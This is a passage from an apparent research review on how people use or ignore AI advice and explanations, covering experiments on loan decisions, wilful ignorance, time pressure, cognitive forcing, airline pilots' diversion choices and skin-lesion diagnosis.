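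It seems to have helped that physicians often adjusted a poor recommendation, for example by accepting the fluid but changing the other drug. Treatments close to the recommendation were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away. A measure that only records whether doctors stopped or accepted the advice would miss these adjustments. The physicians' success did not come from recognising poor recommendations and ignoring them. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Clinical knowledge was therefore a weaker defence here than against the extreme doses in the simulation.

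Physicians' written comments offer a little direct evidence about whether the AI hindered them. Of the 158 physicians who commented, eight said the AI added to their burden. Three of the eight had seen options to consider, five had seen options to avoid, and none had seen the single recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that several options took more effort to understand and drew attention away from the patient. That is plausible, but eight voluntary comments are weak evidence, and advice on what to avoid was also less useful. Twenty-three physicians who saw that advice said they would rather know what to do.

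The experiment varied the advice but not the explanation, so it can't show whether an explanation would have added to the burden or relieved it. Twenty-three physicians, spread almost evenly across the three groups, asked for an explanation of why the AI gave its advice.

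## Loan decisions in which people could decline an explanation

The clinicians who prescribed antibiotics opened the AI's explanations only 9 per cent of the time, and nobody recorded why. An experiment by Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, can separate some of the possible reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and let them choose whether to see an AI's risk score and whether to see its explanation. Some participants stood to lose money if they acted on what the explanation revealed.

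### Two borrowers and a risk score

Participants helped a private American lender decide on real, interest-free loans of $10,000. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one the AI had classed as low risk and one it had classed as high risk. In the design Chan (2025) preregistered in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, participants could either follow the AI and approve one borrower or override it and approve both. *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper, instead describes a single loan to allocate between the two. In both descriptions, participants had to go against the AI to treat the borrowers equally.

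The consequences for borrowers were real, because the lender would follow the responses selected in a random draw. The participants themselves had little at stake. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the 2026 version, some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 only if the loan was repaid.

Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and to vary several things besides pay:

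| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Details about the borrowers | Different race and gender, or a phone number ending in an odd or even digit |
| Access to the explanation | Always shown, never shown, or shown on request |
| Hint given with the choice | None, that the AI might use financial factors, or that it might use demographic ones |
| Content of the explanation | A vague account of how the AI works, alone or with the influence of financial factors, or of financial factors plus race and gender |

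The more detailed explanations used SHAP, a common method for dividing a prediction among the facts that went into it. SHAP adds each fact to every possible combination of the others and averages the resulting changes. Suppose an AI puts the risk of default at 10 per cent with no information about a borrower, 20 per cent given only a gap in employment, 14 per cent given only the borrower's gender, and 30 per cent given both. The employment gap adds 10 points on its own and 16 when gender is already included, so its share is the average, 13 points. Gender adds 4 points on its own and 10 when the gap is already included, so its share is 7. The two shares add up to the full rise of 20 points. A participant who sees such a breakdown learns that the high-risk label is not based only on the borrower's finances.

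### More interest in the score than in the reasons

About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk score, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those on fixed pay to see the score. They were also more likely to skip the explanation, and the difference was about 10 percentage points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

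Altiorem gives the gap as 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 per cent. Taken literally, these figures imply that about 45 per cent of people on fixed pay skipped the explanation, and about 54 per cent of those paid on repayment did. Chan's paper is still a working paper, and its full text is a better source for exact estimates than summaries of different versions.

Opening the explanation could change the decision. When it revealed that race and gender had contributed to the higher predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally, according to Altiorem. This 40.6 per cent increase implies a rise from roughly 18 to 26 per cent. Most people apparently didn't change their decision, but some did, so opening the explanation could cost someone a bonus.

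This complicates the cost-benefit account from the maze studies, in which a larger reward for being right makes checking the AI more worthwhile. Chan's repayment bonus gave people a reason to want accurate predictions, and they opened the score more often. But the bonus also set their interests against those of high-risk borrowers, so they had something to lose by acting on evidence of discrimination.

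### Effort and discomfort

One loan officer may skip an explanation because reading it takes effort. Another may skip it because they suspect it will show that the AI rated a borrower lower because she is a woman, which would force them to choose between earning a bonus and treating her fairly. A shorter explanation might persuade the first officer to read it but would not address the second officer's reason for avoiding it.

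Under the definition in *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), only the second officer would be actively avoiding information. The definition requires that people know the information is available, and that they either have free access to it or would refuse it even if it were free. Skipping an explanation just to save effort doesn't qualify, because reading it takes time and attention that people could use for something else.

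The two officers behave identically, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. Chan's control condition can help, because it replaces race and gender with phone numbers. Let *S* be the share of people who skip the explanation in each group. The extra skipping that depends on both the pay and the demographic content is then:

$$(S_{\text{repayment, demographics}} - S_{\text{fixed, demographics}}) - (S_{\text{repayment, phone}} - S_{\text{fixed, phone}})$$

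If people skip explanations only because reading is tedious, both differences should be about equal and the result should be near zero. It should also be near zero if people paid on repayment are just in more of a hurry, because they would skip the phone-number version more often too. With invented skipping rates of 54, 45, 46 and 45 per cent, the result is 9 − 1 = 8 points, which effort is unlikely to account for.

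Chan found that the gap between the pay groups almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, and that it also shrank when the explanation was framed as purely financial. The participants paid on repayment were evidently reacting to what the explanation might contain, since they were not as averse to explanations in general.

Chan calls the pattern consistent with wilful ignorance, but the control doesn't rule out indifference. Someone who cares only about the bonus may see no use in learning about race and gender, while someone on fixed pay may be curious about whether the AI is fair. That would also produce a gap that disappears with phone numbers, even if no one felt uncomfortable. A stronger test would offer people a small payment to read the explanation, since it would be hard to call a loan officer merely indifferent if they turned down money to avoid a short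 explanation. Golman and colleagues describe such a test with medical results, in which 16 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one type of herpes.

### How much ignorance is deliberate

Economists have studied this kind of avoidance since 2007, when Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced what is now known as the moral wiggle room game. As described in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a player chooses between $6 and $5 without knowing which choice is better for a stranger, who will get either $1 or $5. The player can find out for free by clicking a button. In the original experiment, 44 per cent chose without finding out. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of games of this type with 6,531 participants, found an average of 40 per cent. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could remain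 ignorant than when they were given the information.

Not all of these people were necessarily protecting their consciences. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this with 6,421 participants by adding a version in which the $6 or $5 went to another stranger instead of the player. Players in this version had nothing to gain, so any ignorance that remained must have had a cause other than hiding from a selfish choice, and a good deal remained. Exley and Kessler estimate that the effect of wanting to look good, to oneself or to others, is less than half as large as the usual comparison suggests. That comparison subtracts the share of people who choose selfishly when they know the facts from the share who stay ignorant. Laziness, inattention and confusion may account for much of the rest. The results held when the payoffs were ten times larger.

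Chan's fixed-pay group resembles this version of the game, because its members' pay didn't depend on whether the loan was repaid. If nearly half of them skipped the explanation anyway, the repayment bonus accounts for only a small part of the skipping. Some people on fixed pay may have wanted to avoid an unpleasant discovery, but many were probably uninterested or doubted that the reasons would help. Those last two motives are closer to the ones that matter for a doctor facing a screen of explanations, and the loan experiment provides less evidence about them.

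The repayment group may have seen the explanation as a kind of obstacle that the advertising research doesn't cover. Evidence of discrimination could make people give up their goal, rather than just delay them as an advertisement does.

Other participants disapproved of choosing not to know. Chan let them cut the bonuses of people who had made a selfish decision, for 1 cent per dollar cut. Altiorem reports that they took 13.3 per cent of earnings from people whose pay depended on repayment and who had accepted a biased recommendation, and that penalties were 51 per cent higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias. By contrast, Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance gave people some protection from blame.

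In an earlier experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when the information appeared by default than when they had to ask for it. An organisation worried about discrimination might therefore do better to show the relevant part of an explanation by default than to put it behind a button.

The participants were members of the public acting as loan officers for a bonus of at most $1. Professional loan officers may fear a complaint of discrimination, which could lead them either to read the explanation or to avoid seeing it. They also make such decisions repeatedly and would soon learn what the explanations tend to show.

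### An employment gap with an innocent cause

People may also decline explanations because they misjudge how useful the explanations are. The second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) removed the conflict between fairness and pay. Its registered plan was for 1,000 participants to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan, with a bonus for being right. The applicant had a two-year gap in employment, and the AI had labelled them high risk. Participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

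Chan used a standard procedure to encourage honest bids. Each participant named the most they would pay for an explanation, and a random draw then set the price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they bought the explanation at that price. Bidding less than the explanation was worth to them couldn't lower the price, and it could make them miss an explanation they wanted.

After the first bid, everyone learned from a free private note that the applicant had spent the two years on an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed. The AI was trained on records in which a gap usually meant dismissal, so its assessment of this applicant might have been wrong. Participants then bid again.

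Some participants could see the explanation only after making their final prediction, when it could no longer help them, so their bids measured only curiosity. Chan also gave half of the participants a short guide to how the note and the explanation were related.

### Why the note and the explanation are worth more together

The note shows that the gap is harmless, but the decision-maker needs the explanation to know whether the gap is why the AI labelled the applicant high risk. If the gap was the main reason, the label is probably a mistake. But the note gives little reason to doubt the label if the main reason was something else, such as missed payments.

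To illustrate the gain with invented numbers, suppose the gap is the main reason for half of such labels. Without the note, an applicant labelled high risk has a 70 per cent chance of defaulting whatever the main reason. With the note, the chance falls to 20 per cent if the gap was the main reason and stays at 70 per cent otherwise.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
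| Without the note | Predict default: 70% likely to be right | Predict default either way: 70% |
| With the note | Predict repayment: 55% | Predict repayment if the gap was the reason (80%), otherwise default (70%): 75% on average |

Averaging the two possibilities gives a 45 per cent chance of default (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 70), so a participant who has only the note and predicts repayment will be right 55 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The explanation raises the chance of a correct prediction by 20 points. Without the note, the explanation changes nothing, because the participant would predict default whatever it contained. If a correct prediction earned $2, the explanation would be worth 40 cents to someone with the note and, curiosity aside, nothing to someone without it.

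Bids fell by 25.6 per cent after the note, when they should have gone up. They rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when Chan guided participants through the two cases.

A likely reason is that people treated the note as a substitute for the explanation. Someone who has just learned that the gap was harmless may feel the matter is settled. To see the explanation's value, they have to imagine each thing it might reveal and work out what they would predict in each case. Economists call this contingent reasoning, and *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019) found that a substantial part of the difficulty comes from not knowing which case is real.

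The size of the fall in bids is less certain than the difference between the two groups. Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so bids may have fallen partly because people were losing interest by the second one. But people who received the guide bid in the same order, and their bids rose. The guide might have hinted that Chan expected higher bids, although it would have done so by spelling out a correct argument.

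Doctors are often in the same position as the participant with the note. For example, a doctor may know that one blood result is wrong because the sample was contaminated. That matters to an AI's warning only if the AI relied on that result, and an explanation can show whether it did. If doctors reason like Chan's participants, they may skip explanations when their own knowledge makes those explanations most useful. But doctors may well do better than those participants, since clinicians in interviews particularly wanted reasons when the AI disagreed with their own judgement.

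Explanations that people don't have to ask for can help them use their private knowledge. In a separate study, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people forecast demand for products and could see an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average its forecasts with their own, which raised their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used cut their errors by 25 per cent, because they could better judge when and how to depart from its forecasts. This suggests people can make good use of such information even if they wouldn't have paid for it.

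### Food facts and careful readers

Chan's experiments recorded only whether people wanted explanations. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) also measured how carefully people read them. They asked 810 online volunteers to imagine preparing a nutrition pamphlet for a children's health organisation and to judge whether ten claims about food, such as that pregnant women should eat for two, were facts or myths. The volunteers could answer alone, or click to see ChatGPT's answer and then click again for a short explanation.

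Volunteers opened the AI's answer for 30 per cent of the claims and its explanation for 23 per cent, so about three-quarters of the time, those who opened the answer also opened the explanation. The drop in the loan experiment was much larger, from 80 to 45 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the food explanations contained facts about the claim itself and were unlikely to make anyone uncomfortable. Still, it suggests that people who choose to consult an AI aren't generally averse to its explanations.

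Mei and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure how people usually make decisions. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, vigilant people, who gather and weigh information before deciding, did not ask for the AI's answers more often than others. They were also no more likely to open the explanations, but when they did, they spent longer reading them, by about half a second for each extra point on a 12-point vigilance scale. The average reading time was 14 seconds, and a volunteer one standard deviation above the average for vigilance would read for only about 2.4 seconds longer than one equally far below it.

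Vigilant readers may have spent the extra time checking carefully. But people who knew less than average about nutrition also spent longer on the explanations, about 4 seconds more than those who knew more than average, possibly just because they found the explanations harder to follow. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between decision-making styles, so there is no sign that the extra time made vigilant readers more accurate.

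People who scored high on buckpassing, the tendency to leave decisions to others, opened the AI's answer for 33 per cent of the claims, compared with 25 per cent for low scorers. This link fell just short of significance once Mei and colleagues accounted for age, education and similar factors. Buckpassers were not significantly more likely to open the explanations, and they spent less time on the ones they opened. That difference, like the extra time vigilant readers spent, would not have been visible from click counts alone.

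Consulting the AI was risky because Mei and colleagues had arranged for it to be wrong on four of each volunteer's ten claims:

| | Right after opening the AI's answer | Right without opening it |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 90% | 84% |
| AI wrong | 23% | 57% |

People probably opened the answer when they were unsure, so the table doesn't isolate the AI's effect. But people who were guessing would be right about half the time, and 23 per cent is far below that, so the wrong answers must have misled many of them. Reading the explanation was not much of a safeguard, because for most of the wrong answers Mei and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for arguments that people might use to support the false position. The table combines people who read the explanation with people who saw only the answer, so it can't show whether the arguments made decisions worse.

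The AI was wrong 40 per cent of the time, so these figures imply that people were right about 63 per cent of the time when they opened its answer and 73 per cent when they didn't. ChatGPT's original answers were right for 27 of the 30 claims in the full set. If the AI had been that accurate and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 83 per cent of the time when they opened its answer and 81 per cent when they didn't. Leaving the answer unopened was therefore sensible in this experiment, but would have made little difference with ChatGPT's original answers.

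Mei and colleagues acknowledge that misjudging a food claim has mild consequences, and the pamphlet was imaginary. The questionnaire measured vigilance as a habit that people reported in themselves, so the study can't show whether the same person would read more carefully when making a serious decision.

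## Time pressure and the moment at which advice appears

In most systems the designer decides when people see an AI's explanation, but some let people open it with a click when they want it. Advice can appear with the question, after the person has given their own answer, or gradually while they work. Someone in a hurry may want it as early as possible, but a person who sees the AI's answer first has less reason to work out their own.

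### Sick aliens and two timers

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) reports the most direct test. The researchers asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens with an AI's help. They fixed the AI's error rate in advance, so the results have dated less than those from a real 2023 system would have.

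Each alien is a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. One alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Its rules allow tranquillisers for a thirsty, bloated patient with a migraine and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure isn't on the list, but under another rule brain fog leads to it, so tranquillisers are correct. Vitamins are also correct by a similar route, but tranquillisers are the best choice because they treat four of the listed symptoms and vitamins only three.

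The AI recommended a medicine and gave one intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. It chose the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. An inferior medicine scored half a point, so someone who always copied the AI would average 0.70 points.

One group of participants saw the advice with the puzzle. A second group had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. A third group got a random mix of early advice, late advice and no advice, and a fourth group never got any.

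Swaroop and colleagues created time pressure with two on-screen timers. One counted down the whole shift. The other allowed 60 seconds per alien. It turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, but nothing happened to people who overran.

In a first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Once they had worked against the clock, they kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, which blurred the comparison. For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with timers or without. The arrows show the change from no timers to timers:

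| Arrangement | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | Not applicable |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's final answer, including any the participant would have chosen without the AI's advice.

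The AI's advice helped more under time pressure. Timers lowered scores by 15 points for people without advice and by at most 3 points for people with it. Without timers, the timing of the advice did not significantly affect score, speed or overreliance. With timers, people who saw the advice at the start were about 14 seconds faster than those who had to answer before seeing it, and they followed more of the AI's bad recommendations, but the two groups scored about the same.

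### Why early advice was faster

The timers must have changed what people did with the advice, because without timers early advice saved only 3 seconds. With or without timers, someone who saw a recommended medicine first could check it by following one chain of rules, while someone who had to answer first had to search through all the medicines and then read the advice.

The rise in overreliance suggests that people in a hurry checked less or stopped checking sooner. Stopping early is tempting with the inferior medicines because a quick check shows that the medicine is correct, and only a longer search reveals a better one. Swaroop and colleagues also suggest that a recommendation acts as an anchor, a starting point that people move away from only with effort. Under time pressure, people stop making that effort sooner.

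People could adopt much more bad advice and still score about as well, partly because the AI's advice was wrong or inferior for 40 per cent of the aliens, so a 15-point difference in overreliance affects only about 6 aliens in every 100. Some of those still earned half a point, and people who accept advice readily also benefit from more of the good advice. The same difference in overreliance would be far more serious in a task where every bad recommendation was dangerous, like the sepsis overdoses.

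Early advice also let people treat more patients. At the average speeds under time pressure, they could treat about 29 aliens in a 20-minute shift with early advice and 22 with late advice. Multiplying these numbers by the average scores gives roughly 22 points with early advice and 17 with late advice. But people with early advice would also lose more points to bad prescriptions, about 8 compared with 5. Early advice is better if waiting harms patients, but perhaps not if they can safely wait.

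The effect of a deadline also depends on whether it applies before or after the AI's advice appears. Swaroop and colleagues cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the advice and gave a final answer. Cutting the time for the final answer usually made people rely on the AI less, perhaps because they had no time to reconsider. Cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect.

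People rushed under the 30-second deadline in the hotel review experiment, and Haduong and Smith conclude that they relied on the AI. But those who saw explanations switched to the AI's correct answers less often under the deadline, so they may simply have made worse use of the advice.

### People prone to overreliance

Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how often they adopted bad recommendations. The half that adopted them less often scored higher than both the AI and people working without it, while the other half did not reliably beat both.

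Part of this difference comes from the method, because people who reject bad advice score better. Swaroop and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, sorting people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and scoring them on the last ten. The pattern held in almost every case. Overreliance seems to be a fairly stable habit, at least over 20 minutes, although personality questionnaires didn't significantly predict who had it.

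The two groups also seemed to need advice at different moments. Among people who received the mixture under time pressure, those prone to overreliance scored about 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles they scored about the same either way and were quicker with early advice. The less reliant group scored well on hard puzzles with early advice, which also saved them time.

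Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a system could adapt by having people who overrely on AI answer hard cases before seeing its advice. They didn't build or test such a system, and the finding behind the suggestion comes from an exploratory analysis of perhaps two dozen people in each group. To identify people who overrely, the system would also have to detect when its own advice was wrong, which is much harder on a hospital ward than in an experiment about invented aliens. Varying the advice can also change how people treat it. Without timers, people who got the mixture adopted more bad early advice than people who always got their advice early. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely more on advice they see less often. The effect disappeared under time pressure.

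### Reading less when the AI agrees

Asking for a first answer also changes which explanations people read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants studied a table of grades and background details, gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again. The AI was right about 73 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while the others also saw which details had influenced it most, shown as highlights in the table, a bar chart or a written text.

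When the AI agreed with their first answer, people took about half as long to give their final answer as when it disagreed. They spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 45 per cent of cases.

Spillner and colleagues also tested whether participants read the explanations by hiding in one of them an instruction to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent failed this one. A few may have read the instruction and ignored it because it was so odd, but most probably never read it. The student was the easiest case in the set, and the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer, so they had little reason to read the explanation.

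These people were not careless, since their accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before they saw the AI's prediction to 72.3 per cent afterwards. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent of those that took more than 20 seconds.

Slow answers contain more errors because people took longer when the AI disagreed with them, and disagreements are harder to get right. This would happen even if reading the explanations did not make people less accurate. When the AI disagreed, people switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right (a RAIR of 0.48) and 34 per cent of the time when it was wrong (an RSR of 0.66). Their accuracy across all disagreements must therefore lie between 48 and 66 per cent. Their overall accuracy was 72.3 per cent, so it must have been higher than that when the AI agreed.

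Reading may still have misled some people. Participants with no experience of AI who saw written explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73 per cent of the time) as when it was right (77 per cent). But the link between time and accuracy can't show that reading misled them, and Spillner and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they had collected the data to answer other questions.

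### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from research on how doctors make decisions. A checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor's first impression and makes them consider other diagnoses. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

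Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of forcing:

- **On request:** people had to click to see the AI's suggestion and explanation.
- **Answer first:** people chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- **Waiting:** people watched a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, they followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people given one of the three kinds of forcing. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time for the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

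Across all meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57 per cent) and without it (56 per cent). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt slightly when the AI was right, and the published averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing is therefore most worthwhile when following a bad recommendation does more damage than rejecting a good one. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best.

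Having to answer first also does little to prevent overreliance when people have no idea of the answer, because they have little reason to defend a guess. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, gave 34 people six seconds to identify the object in a blurred image and six more to answer again with an AI's help. Participants relied on the AI appropriately when the image was easy, but overrelied on it when recordings of their brain activity indicated high mental effort. Heat maps explaining the AI's answer had no significant effect.

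### When friction feels like an obstacle

Forcing designs work by getting in people's way, so people may well resent them. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings differed less than this suggests. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they found the task no more difficult. They liked the system only slightly less (3.62 against 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance.

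The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. But this correlation could arise even if the forcing annoyed nobody, because someone who trusts an AI will tend both to like it and to follow its mistakes. Nobody asked participants whether having to click, answer first or wait had hindered them.

The effect on time is clearer: under time pressure, participants who had to answer before seeing the advice spent 14 seconds more on each alien than those who saw it immediately. A clinician might tolerate a 30-second wait for one difficult diagnosis but not for the fortieth routine prescription of the day.

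Partial explanations, which reduced overreliance in the network and text-correction tasks, leave some of the reasoning to the user instead of imposing a delay. The alien doctor's advice was somewhat similar, since it named low blood pressure but left the participant to work out the rest of the rule. People may find this less irritating than a delay because they are working on the problem instead of waiting for a message to disappear. This is a guess, and it wouldn't hold for anyone who can't complete the missing steps.

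Any kind of friction may also lose its effect as people get used to it. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 47 people read 50 short biographies and guessed each person's profession with an AI's help. As they went on, they decided faster and overrelied on the AI more, including those who did the work in ten short sessions with breaks of at least an hour. The experiment didn't include forcing, but it is a reason to doubt that habits measured in a 15-minute study will last for months.

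### Helping pilots before the emergency

When advice arrives as a finished answer, people have to check a conclusion they had no part in reaching. In interviews for Zhang's thesis, eight airline pilots discussed prototypes of a system for choosing where to land when a flight can't reach its destination. They said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but they also didn't want to have to question each recommendation, which they thought would burden them more than it helped. They came unusually close to saying that such advice would hinder them, though they had never used the system in flight.

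*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested an alternative with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. All of them had a table of nearby airports with details such as the weather, the runway and the fuel that would be left on arrival. Eight pilots had only this table. Another eight also received up to three recommended airports once an emergency began, with coloured highlights showing where an airport barely met or failed a criterion. A third group received no recommendations, but the system highlighted possible problems at the airports throughout the flight. The last group had the third group's highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

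Each pilot faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack between Tenerife and Munich, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport. The Hamburg case contained a trap. The AI favoured Hanover, which was close and had good connections to Hamburg, but it didn't take account of traffic, and many other diverted flights would be heading there too. Zhang and colleagues counted it as overreliance if a pilot chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

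| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group with the table (p = 0.02). The experiment is reasonable evidence that a recommendation can stop experts from thinking of something the AI has left out. It is much weaker evidence that hints are safer, because a difference between six pilots and three or four could easily be chance. The hints also introduced a bias by marking slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe.

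In the Hamburg case, the pilots had plenty of time, so haste can't explain the overreliance. The coloured highlights couldn't show what the AI had left out, since they covered only the criteria it had used. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the AI ignored anything missing from the table, but most of those given only recommendations still didn't think about traffic.

Pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than pilots given only hints. In the extremely urgent heart attack case, pilots given both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those given only recommendations, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots given both had used the hints to plan for an emergency before it happened, and the recommendation then confirmed their plan, while pilots with only the recommendation had to check it from scratch. In the engine failure case, the pilots first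 had to deal with the engine for several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved and their earlier plans were less useful.

Of the 32 pilots, 17 found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One warned that a pilot who wants to question the computer and also use everything it offers will "need ages to figure it all out". All 32 accepted the hints, but they most valued having the information in one place, which even the table without AI provided.

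Few pilots asked how the AI worked, but seventeen wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. A goal-focused pilot may find a short definition of a figure more useful than an explanation of how the AI weighed the criteria.

Based on these results, Zhang and colleagues proposed a broader approach they call process-oriented support. The AI would help with the hardest parts of reaching a decision and give any recommendation late, as a confirmation or a challenge. Pilots suggested that the system could hide very bad airports, ask them for their criteria before recommending anything, or hold back its recommendation until they had decided. One pilot compared holding back the recommendation to a captain keeping quiet so that the first officer will give an independent opinion. Zhang and colleagues tested continuous hints, both alone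 and combined with recommendations, but not the pilots' suggestions or the proposal as a whole.

### Which moment suits which task

The experiments support some choices of timing directly, while others are inferences from how people behaved:

| When the help appears | What it probably suits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before a decision is needed, as hints | Work with quiet periods in which people can prepare | Tested with pilots, in small groups |
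| With the question | Urgent work with a reliable AI, where errors are minor or easy to spot | Speed and overreliance tested with aliens; use in real emergencies inferred |
| After a first answer | Decisions where people can form their own view and bad advice is costly | Tested with meals and aliens; use by professionals inferred |
| On request | Experienced people who need reasons only occasionally | Tested with meals as one kind of forcing; use by experts inferred |
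| Only when the AI disagrees | Routine work in which most cases are clear | Inferred from the time people spent in the student study |
| After the event | Emergencies, training and reviews of past errors | Inferred |

When explanations appear only on request, people often decline ones that would be useful to them. Showing explanations only on disagreement avoids this and fits what clinicians have asked for in interviews. But the system can't detect a disagreement until the person has answered, so this timing has the same drawback as making people answer first. It also gives people no explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake. In the student study, people changed fewer than 1 per cent of the answers that the AI had agreed with, so when both were wrong, the error almost always remained.

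An explanation read after the decision comes too late to improve it, but also can't delay it. A doctor could treat the patient first and read the AI's reasons once the outcome is known. Over many cases, the doctor might learn how often the AI is wrong and whether its explanations reveal the errors. The loan officer in the earlier example needed to know both things before deciding whether an explanation was worth reading. The participants in the alien and student studies couldn't learn them, because nobody told them during the main task which of their answers were right.

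## Skin diagnoses, business proposals and the form of an explanation

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared three forms of explanation with a bare prediction, among both the public and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Among the public, reasons written in fluent English helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong.

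### Moles and rashes

Xu and colleagues asked 623 people with no medical background to look at 12 photographs each and tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. Their 12 photographs could show any of 34 skin conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease, and they had to type in the three diagnoses they thought most likely.

Everyone saw an AI's prediction and how confident it was. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw one of three explanations:

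- A heat map highlighted the parts of the photograph that had contributed most to the prediction.
- A set of similar images showed other cases with the diagnosis the AI had predicted.
- A short text gave reasons for the prediction in plain language, such as the irregular border of a mole.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote each text in support of a prediction made by a separate image classifier.

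The AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs shown to each member of the public, and an average of about 9.5 of the 12 shown to each doctor. Some participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction from the start. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the doctors had only a photograph and could not question or examine the patient.

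### More influence, right or wrong

The table shows how much the public's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when people had the AI's help:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With generated text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

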